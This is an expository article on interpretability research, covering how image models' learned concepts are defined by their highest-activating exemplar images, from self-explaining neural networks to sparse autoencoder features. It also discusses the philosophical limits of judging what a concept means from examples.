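# Defining a model's concepts by the images that activate them most, and judging whether the concepts are distinct

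## What a learned concept is and why it is shown through images

An image model is a neural network that takes a picture as input and computes something from it, such as a class label ("zebra") or a list of numbers that summarises the content. Along the way it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, some of which correspond to things people recognise. One is high for pictures with the texture of dog fur, and another is high for pictures of many kinds of ball. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain the inside of such networks in terms people can understand, call these quantities features or concepts. These concepts emerge during training, as the network adjusts to do its task better, without anyone designing them, and they come without names.

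To show what a learned concept represents, researchers usually run a large collection of images through the model and display the few that activate the concept most. If people can see what these images have in common, the researchers call the concept interpretable.

A learned concept here is a function that takes an image x and returns a number h_i(x), the activation of concept i on that image. People may not have the same concept, or a word for it.

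### From an image to activations

An image enters the network as a grid of pixel values and passes through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. In a convolutional network, long the standard type for images, a layer contains a set of detectors, called units or neurons, and each detector runs on every small patch of the previous layer's output. In InceptionV1, the photograph classifier that *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) takes as its example, each detector runs on hundreds of overlapping patches per image. Every position in the image therefore gets its own list of numbers, called the activation vector, with one number per detector and perhaps 512 in all. Early layers of InceptionV1 respond to textures and simple patterns, middle layers to things like eyes, leaves and water, and the last layers to something close to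 the classes the network assigns to images.

The numbers have no units and mean little to a reader. If detector 97 has the value 7.3 on some photograph, a reader can't tell from that alone what it detects.

Strictly, a unit is one detector at one position, and a channel is the same detector at all positions, though many writers say "unit" for both. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential guide to depicting what parts of a network respond to, mostly depicts channels. A channel yields a grid of values per image, so anyone who wants a single activation for the whole image has to combine them. Suppose an image has 100 positions. A channel that scores 50 at one position and 0 elsewhere has an average of 0.5, while a channel that scores 1 everywhere has an average of 1. The second channel ranks higher by average, but the first ranks higher by maximum. The top images for a channel therefore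 depend on how someone chose to combine its values before looking at any images.

### Units, directions and dictionary features

The simplest candidate for a concept is a single unit or channel, which is easy to find and to use for ranking images. But studying units one at a time assumes that each represents one thing, and some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to unrelated kinds of image, such as cat faces and car bodies.

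Combinations of units are the alternative. Write φ(x) for the activation vector of image x. All possible activation vectors make up the activation space, in which each unit is one axis. A direction v in this space is a list of weights, one per unit, and its activation is the weighted sum

$$h_v(x) = \langle \varphi(x), v\rangle = \sum_j v_j\,\varphi_j(x).$$

Suppose a layer has just two units, of which one responds to black-and-white pictures and the other to mosaics, and let the direction give them the weights 0.6 and 0.8. With invented activations for three images:

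| Image | "Black and white" unit | "Mosaic" unit | Direction: 0.6 × first + 0.8 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white street photograph | 9 | 1 | 6.2 |
| Coloured mosaic | 1 | 9 | 7.8 |
| Black-and-white mosaic | 7 | 7 | 9.8 |

The street photograph ranks first for one unit and the coloured mosaic for the other. The black-and-white mosaic ranks first for the direction, but not for either unit. The two units are modelled on a pair in *Feature Visualization*, which added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, generated an image to match, and got a black-and-white version of the mosaic. A unit is itself a direction, with weight 1 on one axis and 0 on the rest.

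There are infinitely many directions, and it is not obvious which ones to study. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared units with random directions. They used a network for handwritten digits and AlexNet, which classifies photographs, and ranked images not used in training by how strongly they activated single units and then random directions. Both rankings produced rows of images with something visible in common, such as a stroke in the same part of the digit. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole more than in its axes, but they judged the rows by eye and did not count how often each kind looked coherent. Bau, Zhou and others later found units interpretable more often than random directions. In the experience reported in *Feature Visualization*, which falls between these two findings, random directions often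 seem interpretable, but less often than units. If a random direction can produce a row of related images, even less often than a unit does, such a row is poor evidence that the model makes any particular use of that direction.

Sparse autoencoders offer a less arbitrary way to choose. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rewrite the activation vectors of the model under study as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives a common form. With a for the activation vector and h for the dictionary's activations,

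$$h = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(a-b))\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}h + b.$$

The encoder subtracts a constant vector b and computes one score for every dictionary entry. ReLU turns negative scores into zeros, and TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector by adding up the directions of the remaining entries, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts the matrices so that the rebuilt vector â comes close to a. Older versions have no TopK step and instead penalize the total size of the activations. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) notes that this penalty also suppresses weaker features.

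Each dictionary entry is a learned concept, usually called a feature. The dictionary can have from two to more than a hundred times as many entries as the activation vector has dimensions, in the hope that each can stand for one thing. Under TopK, a feature can drop to zero on an image that suits it well because k other features scored higher. This affects which images are shown for the feature, and it doesn't happen with a plain direction, whose activation doesn't depend on how other directions score.

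### Concepts with labels and concepts without

Some concepts in a model don't need images to explain them because people chose their meanings in advance. The output classes of a classifier are the clearest example. Concept bottleneck models also route their computation through units that people have tied to named concepts. In TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a researcher collects images of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images, then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups in activation space. The direction perpendicular to that boundary represents stripes. A set of examples never fully defines a concept, but the researcher knows what the direction is supposed to represent.

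Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, reserves the word "emergent" for concepts that nobody built into the model and that do not correspond to its labelled classes. His example comes from Bau and colleagues, who found that a network that classified scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar", had also acquired a detector for airplanes. With an emergent concept, the number already exists in the model, and someone then has to work out what it tracks.

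Bau and colleagues did this with a fixed list of concepts. Their method, network dissection, compares the image regions where a unit is most active with regions that a separate segmentation method has already labeled. Räz points out that it can never return a concept missing from the list. People who look at the strongly activating regions themselves can name any concept, but they may name the wrong one. Räz suggests that where people see a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

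Sparse autoencoders are trained only on activation vectors, so the concepts they learn are numbered dictionary entries without labels. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* observes that inspecting each entry by hand is infeasible when there are more than 100,000. The most common approach is then to give a language model the same evidence a person would inspect, the samples that activate an entry, and ask what they have in common.

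### Where the method came from

The idea of describing a unit by what activates it most is older than deep learning. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting shapes of light into their eyes. One cell fired strongly at a narrow vertical slit but did not respond to the same slit turned horizontal, or to a large spot covering the whole area to which it was sensitive. When a cell responded too weakly to be mapped with small spots, they changed the size, shape and orientation of the stimulus until they got a clear response. Neuroscientists came to describe cells by their preferred stimulus, the pattern that produces the strongest response.

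Finding the stimulus that best drives a cell took patience and some luck. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, tells how in 1958, after hours of recording, Hubel and Wiesel were sliding a black dot into their instrument when a cell began to fire like a machine gun. In *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque*, Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender (1972) took the search to a later stage of the visual pathway and asked how far cells go on acquiring "more and more specific trigger features". They studied 263 neurons, adding dark, coloured and highly complex shapes to their stimuli as they went. But an experimenter can find only the best of the stimuli tried. *XDream*, a later work on finding preferred stimuli by computer, raises the concern that some untested image might drive a neuron better than any in the hand-chosen sets on which the field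 had relied. A collection of photographs used to characterise a unit in a network has the same weakness.

Artificial networks allow a more direct search, because their derivatives are available. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, named the method activation maximisation, and themselves likened it to the study of individual neurons in the brain. They looked for

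$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h_i(x),$$

the image of fixed overall magnitude ρ with the highest activation. Without that constraint the search could often succeed just by making the pixel values larger. They started from random noise, computed how each pixel should change to raise the activation, took a small step that way, and repeated until the activation stopped growing. On handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, to their surprise. On patches 20 pixels wide the search no longer settled on one answer, and they suspected that the simplicity of the smaller images had made the method work in the first place. The product of such a search is a synthetic exemplar, also called a feature visualisation.

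Erhan and colleagues had first considered a simpler method, taking the training or test images that activate a unit most. But it was unclear how many images to keep, how to combine them into one account, and which part of each image had caused the response. The method spread anyway, and Szegedy and colleagues cited several earlier works that interpreted units by the inputs that maximise their activation. One advantage is that the images are real photographs, whereas optimising an image without further constraints tends to produce noise that activates the unit but resembles nothing. Several photographs can also show variety that one synthetic image hides.

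Activation maximisation has since returned to neuroscience. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) uses the firing rate of a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex to steer an image generator, over repeated rounds, towards images that make the neuron fire faster.

### Present practice

Interpreting a sparse autoencoder's features from their highest-activating examples is still common, according to *From Activation to Intervention* (2026). In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP, a model that OpenAI built to match images with text. They use its features to audit image collections, for instance to detect that about three quarters of the leatherback turtles in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, are on beaches. For each feature, they gather the top-activating images, mark the regions where the feature is active,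 and have the language model GPT-4o write a short description. They don't use the descriptions to sort features into those essential to a class and those that merely accompany it. But a person or a model has to look at the images to learn that a numbered feature statistically linked to turtles represents beaches.

Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026), in *Prototypes of the Mind*, learn 1,000 "prototypes" from the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, and use them to predict brain responses. They show each prototype through images ranked by average activation, and report coherent themes such as zebras, tennis and crowds. An optional step then groups the candidate images by similarity and selects 20 that share a visual theme, which makes the prototypes look more coherent than ranking alone would. However, when they applied the same procedure to components from principal component analysis, a standard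 statistical method, they found no meaningful themes. This suggests that the selection cannot produce a coherent theme from just any component.

Defining a concept by the images that activate it most raises the questions of whether those images show what the concept is and whether they show that it differs from other concepts. If a feature's top 20 images all contain zebras, the feature might respond to zebras, to stripes, or to animals on dry grass. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that coherent top images may not establish whether a feature affects what the model then does. A dictionary of thousands of features may also contain a second feature whose top images are zebras that no viewer can tell from the first set. The two features may represent the same concept, or two concepts that differ only on images not shown.

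## Defining a concept by the images that activate it most

Erhan and colleagues considered describing a unit by its top images but did not settle how many to keep. Nine years later, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wrote the practice as a formula in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). They were designing a classifier that would explain its predictions using learned concepts, so they needed a way to tell people what each concept was.

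### Self-explaining neural networks

Their starting point was linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each input by a fixed weight and adding up the results. People can follow such a model because each input is a measured quantity, each weight gives the size and direction of that input's contribution, and the contributions add up without interacting. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made two changes to give it the power of a deep network. They let the weights depend on the input, so that a neural network computes a new set for every image. They also replaced the pixels with a small number k of learned concepts, since people don't understand pictures one pixel at a time. The model is then

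$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x),$$

where h_i(x) is the activation of concept i and θ_i(x) is its relevance, the weight that the concept has for this particular image. A classifier has a separate set of relevances for each class. Suppose concept 3 has an activation of 2 on some handwritten digit and a relevance of 1.5 for the class "7". It then adds 3 to the score for "7". The explanation of a prediction is the list of concepts with their activations and relevances.

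Without further limits, the relevances could differ wildly between two nearly identical images, and the explanations would differ with them. Training therefore includes a stability term. If the relevances were constants, the chain rule would make the gradient of f with respect to the pixels equal to θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x), where J_h(x) holds the derivatives of the concepts with respect to the pixels. The stability term measures how far the model is from that case:

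$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_h(x) \rVert.$$

When this is small, the model behaves almost like a linear one in the neighbourhood of any given image.

A stable list of relevances is still of little use to someone who doesn't know what concept 3 is. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed three demands on the concepts as a reasonable minimum:

- **Fidelity:** the concepts together should preserve the relevant information in the image.
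- **Diversity:** a few concepts that don't overlap should be enough to represent an image.
- **Grounding:** people should be able to understand each concept immediately.

For fidelity, they trained the concepts as the encoder of an autoencoder, so a decoder has to rebuild the image from the concept activations alone. For diversity, they added a sparsity penalty so that only a few concepts are active on each image. For grounding, they showed the training images that activate each concept most.

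### The exemplar set and its alternatives

Given a pool of images X and a small number l, the exemplar set of concept i is

$$X^{i} = \arg\max_{\hat X \subseteq X,\; |\hat X| = l}\; \sum_{x \in \hat X} h_i(x).$$

This set has the largest total activation of any l images in the pool. To find it, one sorts the pool from highest to lowest activation and keeps the first l images, with some rule for breaking ties, so there is no need to search over subsets.

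The formula selects images by the concept's activation, h_i, without including its relevance, θ_i, so the exemplars may not be the images on which the concept contributes most to the prediction. A concept with activation 9 and relevance 0 on one image adds nothing to the class score, but with activation 3 and relevance 2 on another image it adds 6. Ranking images by the product of activation and relevance would show where the concept matters to the prediction, and might select quite different images.

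Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola mentioned two alternatives, which they left for future work. One is to construct a synthetic input that activates the concept and no other:

$$\arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}}\; h_i(x) - \sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x).$$

Here 𝒳 is the space of all possible inputs, most of which are not real photographs. The first term alone is activation maximisation, and the subtracted sum penalises an image for activating other concepts. Erhan and colleagues used no such penalty, but they later tested the pattern they had found for each unit on the other units, and the responses suggested that the patterns were mostly specific to their own units.

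The other alternative is to look at the learned weights directly. This works well for the first layer of a network, where each unit has one weight per pixel and the weights can be displayed as a small picture. Erhan and colleagues point out that, among inputs of a fixed magnitude, the one that activates such a unit most is proportional to its weights, so maximising the activation gives the same picture as displaying the weights. Units in deeper layers have no weights on pixels. Lee and colleagues had earlier pictured a deeper unit by adding up the pictures of the previous layer's units, each multiplied by the strength of its connection to that unit. Erhan and colleagues object that this method keeps only the strongest connections, with no clear rule for how many, and ignores the nonlinear steps between layers.

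### Grounding after training

The complete training loss of a self-explaining network is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_\theta + \xi\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}.$$

The training loss has terms for the accuracy of the prediction, the stability of the relevances and the quality of the rebuilt image, which includes the sparsity penalty. The constants λ and ξ set their weight. No term covers grounding. The exemplars are chosen only after training, when someone runs the pool through the finished network, so training does not penalize a concept whose top images have nothing visible in common. A different l or a different pool can also change how a concept looks to people without changing the model.

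In *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) use a loss term called grounding, but in a different sense. They train on images from two domains and want the concepts to carry over from one to the other. The grounding term pulls the concept activations of images of the same class towards a shared prototype, which is a running average of activations and doesn't have to be recognisable to people.

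Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola illustrated their method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a network with only a few concepts. The network reached 99.03% accuracy, against 99.11% for a version without the stability term. Next to each explanation they printed a grid of the top training images for every concept. Concept 3 strongly supported the predicted class for both digits they discussed. Its exemplars seemed to show diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in 7s, and both digits had such a stroke. Concept 4, whose exemplars were largely stylised 2s, was also relevant to the second digit but counted against the prediction for the first. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the concepts captured dominant colours and patterns, such as stripes and vertical lines. That network misclassified a deer as a ship, and its explanation suggested that a blue background caused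 the error.

These readings are the authors' own. They tested whether relevance reflects importance by setting a concept's relevance to zero and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They also measured stability, but they assessed intelligibility only qualitatively. Neither numerical test uses the exemplars, so a model could do well on both even if nobody understood its concepts.

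Aman Hussain, Chris Hoenes, Ivan Bardarov and a fourth graduate student later rebuilt the framework from scratch, and one of them described the work in a blog post, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They matched the published accuracy on digits fairly well but had trouble finding examples whose explanations made sense, and those they found were not typical. The post warns against concluding that the original results are invalid, and the students also judged the explanations by eye. But even the published example can be read in more than one way. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola saw diagonal strokes in concept 3, while the post, apparently describing the same figure, reports a horizontal dash together with a diagonal stroke.

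The post also calls it arbitrary to show only the images with the highest activation, since the lowest would lead to a different interpretation of the same concept. This is a serious objection if activations can be negative. Reversing the signs of both h_i and θ_i leaves every product θ_i(x)h_i(x), and so every prediction, unchanged. With a matching change in the decoder, the model is in effect the same, but the images that ranked lowest now rank highest. The objection is weaker for concepts whose activation can't fall below zero, as in most sparse autoencoders, because zero then means that the concept is absent and the two ends of the scale are not interchangeable.

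### Three concepts and eight images

A small example shows how much a concept's definition depends on l and on whether one subtracts the other concepts. It uses three concepts, A, B and C, and eight images with invented activations. The last two columns apply the subtraction used in the synthetic alternative to these existing images.

| Image | A | B | C | A − B − C | B − A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
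| 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 9 | −7 | −11 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 8 | −7 | −9 |
| 7 | 0 | 6 | 7 | −13 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 | −8 | 2 |

At l = 3, A and B both have images 1, 2 and 3 as their exemplar set, so no viewer could tell them apart. C has images 5, 6 and 7. At l = 5, A has images 1 to 5, while B has 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8. A and B now share three of their seven distinct images, so a viewer has some basis for telling them apart.

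A larger l can also make the concepts' exemplar sets overlap more. At l = 3, C had no image in common with A or B, but at l = 5 it shares two images with each of them. Image 5 is now an exemplar of A, although it activates A at only 2, and it is also the image that activates C most. At l = 8, the exemplar set of every concept is the whole pool.

Subtracting the other concepts' activations selects image 4 for A and image 8 for B, which separates the two with one image each. But image 4 activates A at only 3, a third of the maximum. Someone who saw only that image would learn how A differs from B and C, but little about what A responds to most.

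The subtraction also makes the images that define one concept depend on all the other concepts. Without C in the model, B's best image would be 7 instead of 8. Dividing all of C's activations by five has the same effect, even though it doesn't change C's own ranking. Ordinary exemplar sets don't have this problem, because multiplying a concept's activations by a positive number never changes their order.

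### Other choices behind an exemplar set

The image pool matters even in this toy case. Without images 7 and 8, only three images would activate B, so its top five would include two images with an activation of zero. A viewer would try to fit those two into the theme as well. Features from sparse autoencoders are zero on most images, so a small pool can easily contain too few images that activate a given feature.

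Some researchers deliberately limit the images they choose from. Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024), in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, present VisCoIN, a successor to self-explaining networks that builds its concepts on top of an existing classifier. They take the top images either from the whole training set or from one class at a time. If all the top images show one species of bird, they share everything typical of that species, so their shared features are no longer enough to identify the concept. A viewer would have to compare them with images of the same species that activate the concept less.

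The next choice is how to get one number per image for each concept. The encoder that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used for digits already gives each concept a single activation, because its last layer takes input from all positions at once. In VisCoIN, each concept has a small grid of values, which the model combines into one number before it makes its prediction. If images are ranked by that same number, the top images for a concept that counts in favour of a class are also those on which it contributes most to that class, because VisCoIN's weights are fixed for each class. Ranking by the highest value in the grid, or by any other summary that the model doesn't use, would lose this connection.

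The exemplars can be natural or synthetic images. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of synthetic exemplars, lists control over the type and content of the images as one advantage of synthesis. However, Parekh and colleagues find that optimised images tend to fill with repeated patterns that people have trouble recognising, and give the example of a concept for yellow heads on birds. Researchers have since tested which kind of exemplar helps people more.

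### Showing which part of the image matters

The top images alone don't show which feature a concept responds to. A photograph might contain a bird, a branch, a blurred background and a certain light, and the concept may respond to any of these. Parekh and colleagues make this objection to the exemplar sets of earlier self-explaining models. More exemplars help only if they vary in everything except the concept, which is hard to achieve with photographs because, for example, those of birds often include branches.

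A common response is to mark the part of each image where the concept is active. If the concept has a value at every position, the grid of values can be enlarged to the size of the image and laid over it as a heat map, or used to remove the areas below some threshold. This often rules out background objects such as the branch. However, it gives only a location, and a patch of feathers has a colour, a texture and a shape, any of which could be the concept. *From Activation to Intervention* shows two sparse autoencoder features whose top images and marked regions are nearly identical, though one represented whether a pattern was present and the other how dense it was.

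To separate properties that occupy the same place, researchers have used generative editing, in which they change one concept's activation, leave the others alone, and have an image generator draw the result. In VisCoIN, Parekh and colleagues used a small translator network to turn the concept activations into an input for StyleGAN2-ADA, an existing image generator. With the activations unchanged, the generator produces an approximate copy of the original photograph. Multiplying one concept's activation by 4 produces a second picture, and the difference between the two generated pictures shows what the concept contributes. Increasing the activation of a concept relevant to the bronzed cowbird made the bird's red eye larger. The team then named the concept by hand, as they would have with ordinary exemplars.

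They also tested whether a concept changes different images in the same way. For each concept, they generated pairs of pictures, one with the activation set to twice its maximum and one with it set to zero, and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. On pictures made from new photographs, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time for faces, 85% for birds and 82.7% for cars, compared with 50% for guessing. The changes are therefore fairly consistent, but a consistent change can still be a mixture. For example, one concept for faces produced both a squint and a beard. The concept might combine the two, or the translator and the generator might tend to produce them together, and it isn't possible to tell which from the pictures alone. Multiplying by much more than 4 also made the output less reliable.

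*Self-Explaining Neural Networks* uses a simpler version of the same idea. The students replaced the autoencoder with one designed to make its dimensions vary independently, then displayed each concept by changing its value in small steps and decoding each step into a digit. In one row the digit became wider, and in another it tilted. This shows the concept over a range of values, whereas an exemplar set shows only the highest ones. Some of the concepts still overlapped.

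VisCoIN has to learn its concepts and its translator together. *From Activation to Intervention* edits the features of image models that already exist. These models divide an image into patches and compute an activation vector for each. Write a_p for the vector of patch p, h_{p,k} for the activation of feature k there, and w_k for the feature's direction in the autoencoder's dictionary. The edited vector is

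$$a_p' = a_p + (\gamma - 1)\,h_{p,k}\,w_k.$$

Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 removes the feature, and values above 1 strengthen it. The formula adds only feature k's change to the original vector, so the autoencoder's other reconstruction errors don't affect the edit. The edit applies to the patches that account for at least 80% of the feature's total activation, and a separate decoder turns the result back into an image. Judging by its top images, one feature could have represented pale tail feathers, the pose of the tail or birds in flight. Strengthening it turned the tail feathers bright white.

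To see how much such edits add, the researchers gave the language model GPT-5.6-Terra different kinds of evidence about a feature, then showed it two similar new images and had it choose the one with the higher activation. They used 1,000 features per setting, with five pairs each. These are the results for features of the vision model DINOv3, in per cent correct:

| Evidence about the feature | Bird photographs (NABirds) | ImageNet |
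|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| Top images and edits | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| Top images, bottom images and edits | 74.8 | 76.2 |

On the birds, top images did better than a description that the same language model had written from top images, so the description lost some information. Edits added about two points. Images with low activation added almost seven and require no generator. They are useful as a contrast, which supports the students' complaint about showing only the maxima, though for a different reason. But when a feature is zero on almost every image, someone has to choose which of the many images with zero activation to show. On ImageNet, where the classes are easier to tell apart, the edits slightly lowered accuracy for this model.

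An edited image is good evidence about a feature only when the edit has changed that feature, and the edits don't always work as intended. The researchers found that editing a patch feature moved its activation in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases. They did better with features of the summary vector that these models compute for the whole image. The decoder can't draw that vector directly, so they found the patch features that most influence it and edited those together, which gave the right direction in 87% of cases.

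*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a method for explaining the features of an image encoder connected to a language model. The researchers feed the encoder a plain white image, artificially raise one feature's activation, and have the language model describe the picture. Because the image is blank, anything the description mentions must come from the feature or from the language model's own tendencies. The method uses no exemplars or generator, so the choice of image pool doesn't matter, but the explanation is limited to what the language model can put into words.

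### The same formula on multimodal models

The 2018 definition has carried over to much larger models with few changes. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, apply it to a system that captions photographs by passing an image encoder's output to a language model. They study one word at a time. For "dog", they collect the photographs for which both the model's caption and a human caption contain the word, and record the language model's activation vector when it produces "dog". They then decompose these vectors into 20 concept directions, so that each vector is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. A concept's activation for a photograph is its weight in that sum, and its exemplars are the five photographs with the largest activation in absolute value.

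Ranking images by the absolute value of their activations makes no difference in the paper's preferred version, where activations can't be negative. It does matter for principal component analysis, one of the alternatives tested, because a concept can have strong activations of either sign. The five exemplars may then come from opposite ends of the scale and look unrelated, even if each end has a clear theme.

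The narrow pool shapes what the concepts can be. Nearly every exemplar contains a dog, so a viewer has to look for what sets these dogs apart from others. The eight concepts the researchers chose as illustrations include black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, puppies, dogs running or playing, and dogs with cats. One concept collects hot dogs, which are in the pool because their captions contain the word "dog". The pool can't be widened, because the activation is only defined for photographs that make the model write "dog", so there is no way to measure how strongly the "black" concept responds to a black cat.

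In these models, a concept can also be grounded in words. The researchers run its direction through the layer that the language model uses to turn vectors into words, and keep the most probable ones. In the later layers, the decoded words fitted the five photographs better than random words did for the great majority of concepts, according to an automatic score of how well text matches an image. In the early layers they fitted no better than chance, and the match improved noticeably around layers 20 to 25 of 32. Every concept in the early layers still has five exemplars, because five photographs always have the highest activations, whether or not they share a theme.

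## What it takes for such images to give a concept a meaning

Getting from a concept's exemplars to a meaning takes an argument with three premises:

1. The exemplars represent what the concept responds to.
2. People can see a feature that the exemplars share.
3. That feature is what drives the concept's activation.

If all three are true, people who look at the exemplars can know what the concept means.

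A concept's top 20 images misrepresent it if they all show zebras but the concept also responds, slightly less strongly, to pedestrian crossings. If its activation is 9 on zebras and 7 on crossings, and the pool contains at least 20 zebra images, no crossing will appear in the top 20. Researchers check for such cases by looking further down the ranking.

People may also fail to see a shared feature, or disagree about what it is. The digit concept, for example, looked like a diagonal stroke to some people and a dash with a stroke to others. It also matters who is looking. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, point out that the concept "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor but gibberish to a patient. Researchers can test whether people have grasped a shared feature by asking them to predict which new images will activate the concept.

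The third premise is false if people see a real common feature but the activation depends on something else that appears with it. The concept whose exemplars show zebras may respond to their stripes, or to dry grass. This failure is hard to notice because the exemplars would look the same if the concept did respond to zebras.

### What it means for a feature to drive an activation

The claim that stripes drive an activation is a claim about images that may not exist yet. For this to be true, the activation would have to fall if someone removed the stripes from a picture and left everything else alone, and stay about the same if someone kept the stripes and changed everything else.

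Marconato and colleagues use a measure for the second condition, which they adapt from Suter and colleagues. Write G for the feature, R for everything else about the image, and do(·) for setting something deliberately, whatever value it would otherwise have had. In the notation used here, the measure is

$$d\Big(p\big(h_i \mid do(G=g)\big),\; p\big(h_i \mid do(G=g,\,R=r)\big)\Big),$$

where p is the distribution of activations and d is a distance between two distributions. The original version took the difference between their averages. Suppose someone sets G to "striped" and leaves the rest to vary as it usually does, and the average activation is 8. Setting the rest to "shirt, indoors" then lowers the average to 3. The measure is 5, so stripes alone don't explain the activation. If it is zero for every choice of g and r, nothing but G matters. A concept with the same activation on every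 image would also score zero, which is why the first condition is needed as well.

An exemplar set provides neither of these comparisons. It contains only images in which the feature and its usual surroundings already occur together.

### Why examples leave the meaning open

The class of things a term applies to, called its extension, doesn't fix what the term means. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) compares the terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". These may well have the same extension, if every animal with a heart also has a kidney, but they differ in meaning. Someone who tried to learn one of the terms just by looking at the animals it applies to couldn't tell which of the two it was, and seeing more animals wouldn't help.

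Drawings can separate some features that always occur together in photographs. For example, someone can draw a heart without a kidney and run the drawing through the image model. But a closed figure with three straight sides always has three angles, so no picture can show whether a concept responds to the sides or the angles. If a learned concept is only a function from images to activations, there may be no fact about which of the two it detects.

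Quine's terms agree on everything that exists, while the terms Nelson Goodman invented in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* agree only on what people have examined so far. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined before t is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the hypotheses disagree about every emerald that nobody has examined by then.

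Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial because we start with "green" and "blue", so its definition has to mention two colours and a time. He added the word "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise.

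Another of Goodman's invented terms, "emerose", is closer to the situation with exemplar sets. In the wording Chow has collected from the book, it applies "just to emeralds examined before time t, and to roses examined later". If "examined before time t" is replaced with "in the image pool", the definition describes a polysemantic unit whose second kind of image is missing from the pool. For example, a unit that responds to cat faces and car bodies would look like a cat detector to anyone whose pool contained only animals.

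An image pool can lack the decisive image, and chemistry has a real case of the same problem. In March 1962, Neil Bartlett combined xenon with platinum hexafluoride, and it reacted. Xenon had failed to react in chemists' earlier tests, so it had been natural to conclude that the gas was inert. Those earlier results were correct, but they didn't cover platinum hexafluoride.

Räz argues that this is a general problem for methods that detect concepts in networks, because they all specify or recognise a concept through some of its instances. Replacing a set of photographs with one or a few synthetic exemplars doesn't solve the problem, because a person still has to decide what the pictures mean. The constraints that make the synthetic pictures look natural may also add details unrelated to the concept.

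### How far salience and contrast help

People often learn words from a few examples, and nobody concludes that "green" means grue, because people first consider the features that are salient, or stand out. This is a good reply to Goodman's more extreme cases. A network also has no access to the date on which someone examined an image, so it can't compute "grue" literally, and there is little reason to worry that it has learned anything so strange.

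Salience helps people learn a concept from examples because the teacher and the learner notice much the same things, but a network may respond to things that people overlook. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, created 18 classes of simple drawings and gave them invented names such as "dax". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and either a clean or a fuzzy outline. They showed 150 people three examples of every class and asked them to classify new drawings. Across 1,500 answers, the majority label was correct 63% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. People regularly confused classes that differed only in whether the outline was clean or fuzzy.

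Neural networks got about 98% right on drawings of the same classes. The comparison isn't fair, because the networks had 1,000 training images per class and people had three, but it shows that a network can reliably use a difference that people have trouble seeing. If a learned concept responded to fuzzy outlines and its top images happened to be mostly ovals, people might well call it an oval detector.

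Contrasting images, which the concept does not respond to, help more. Suppose the zebra concept has an activation of 0 on a brown horse in a dry field and 8 on a black-and-white striped shirt. The horse rules out dry grass and the shape of the animal as the whole explanation, and the shirt rules out "striped animal". "Stripes" and "black and white" both remain possible, and a shirt with red and orange stripes would distinguish them. If each new image rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten images can single out one candidate from about a thousand.

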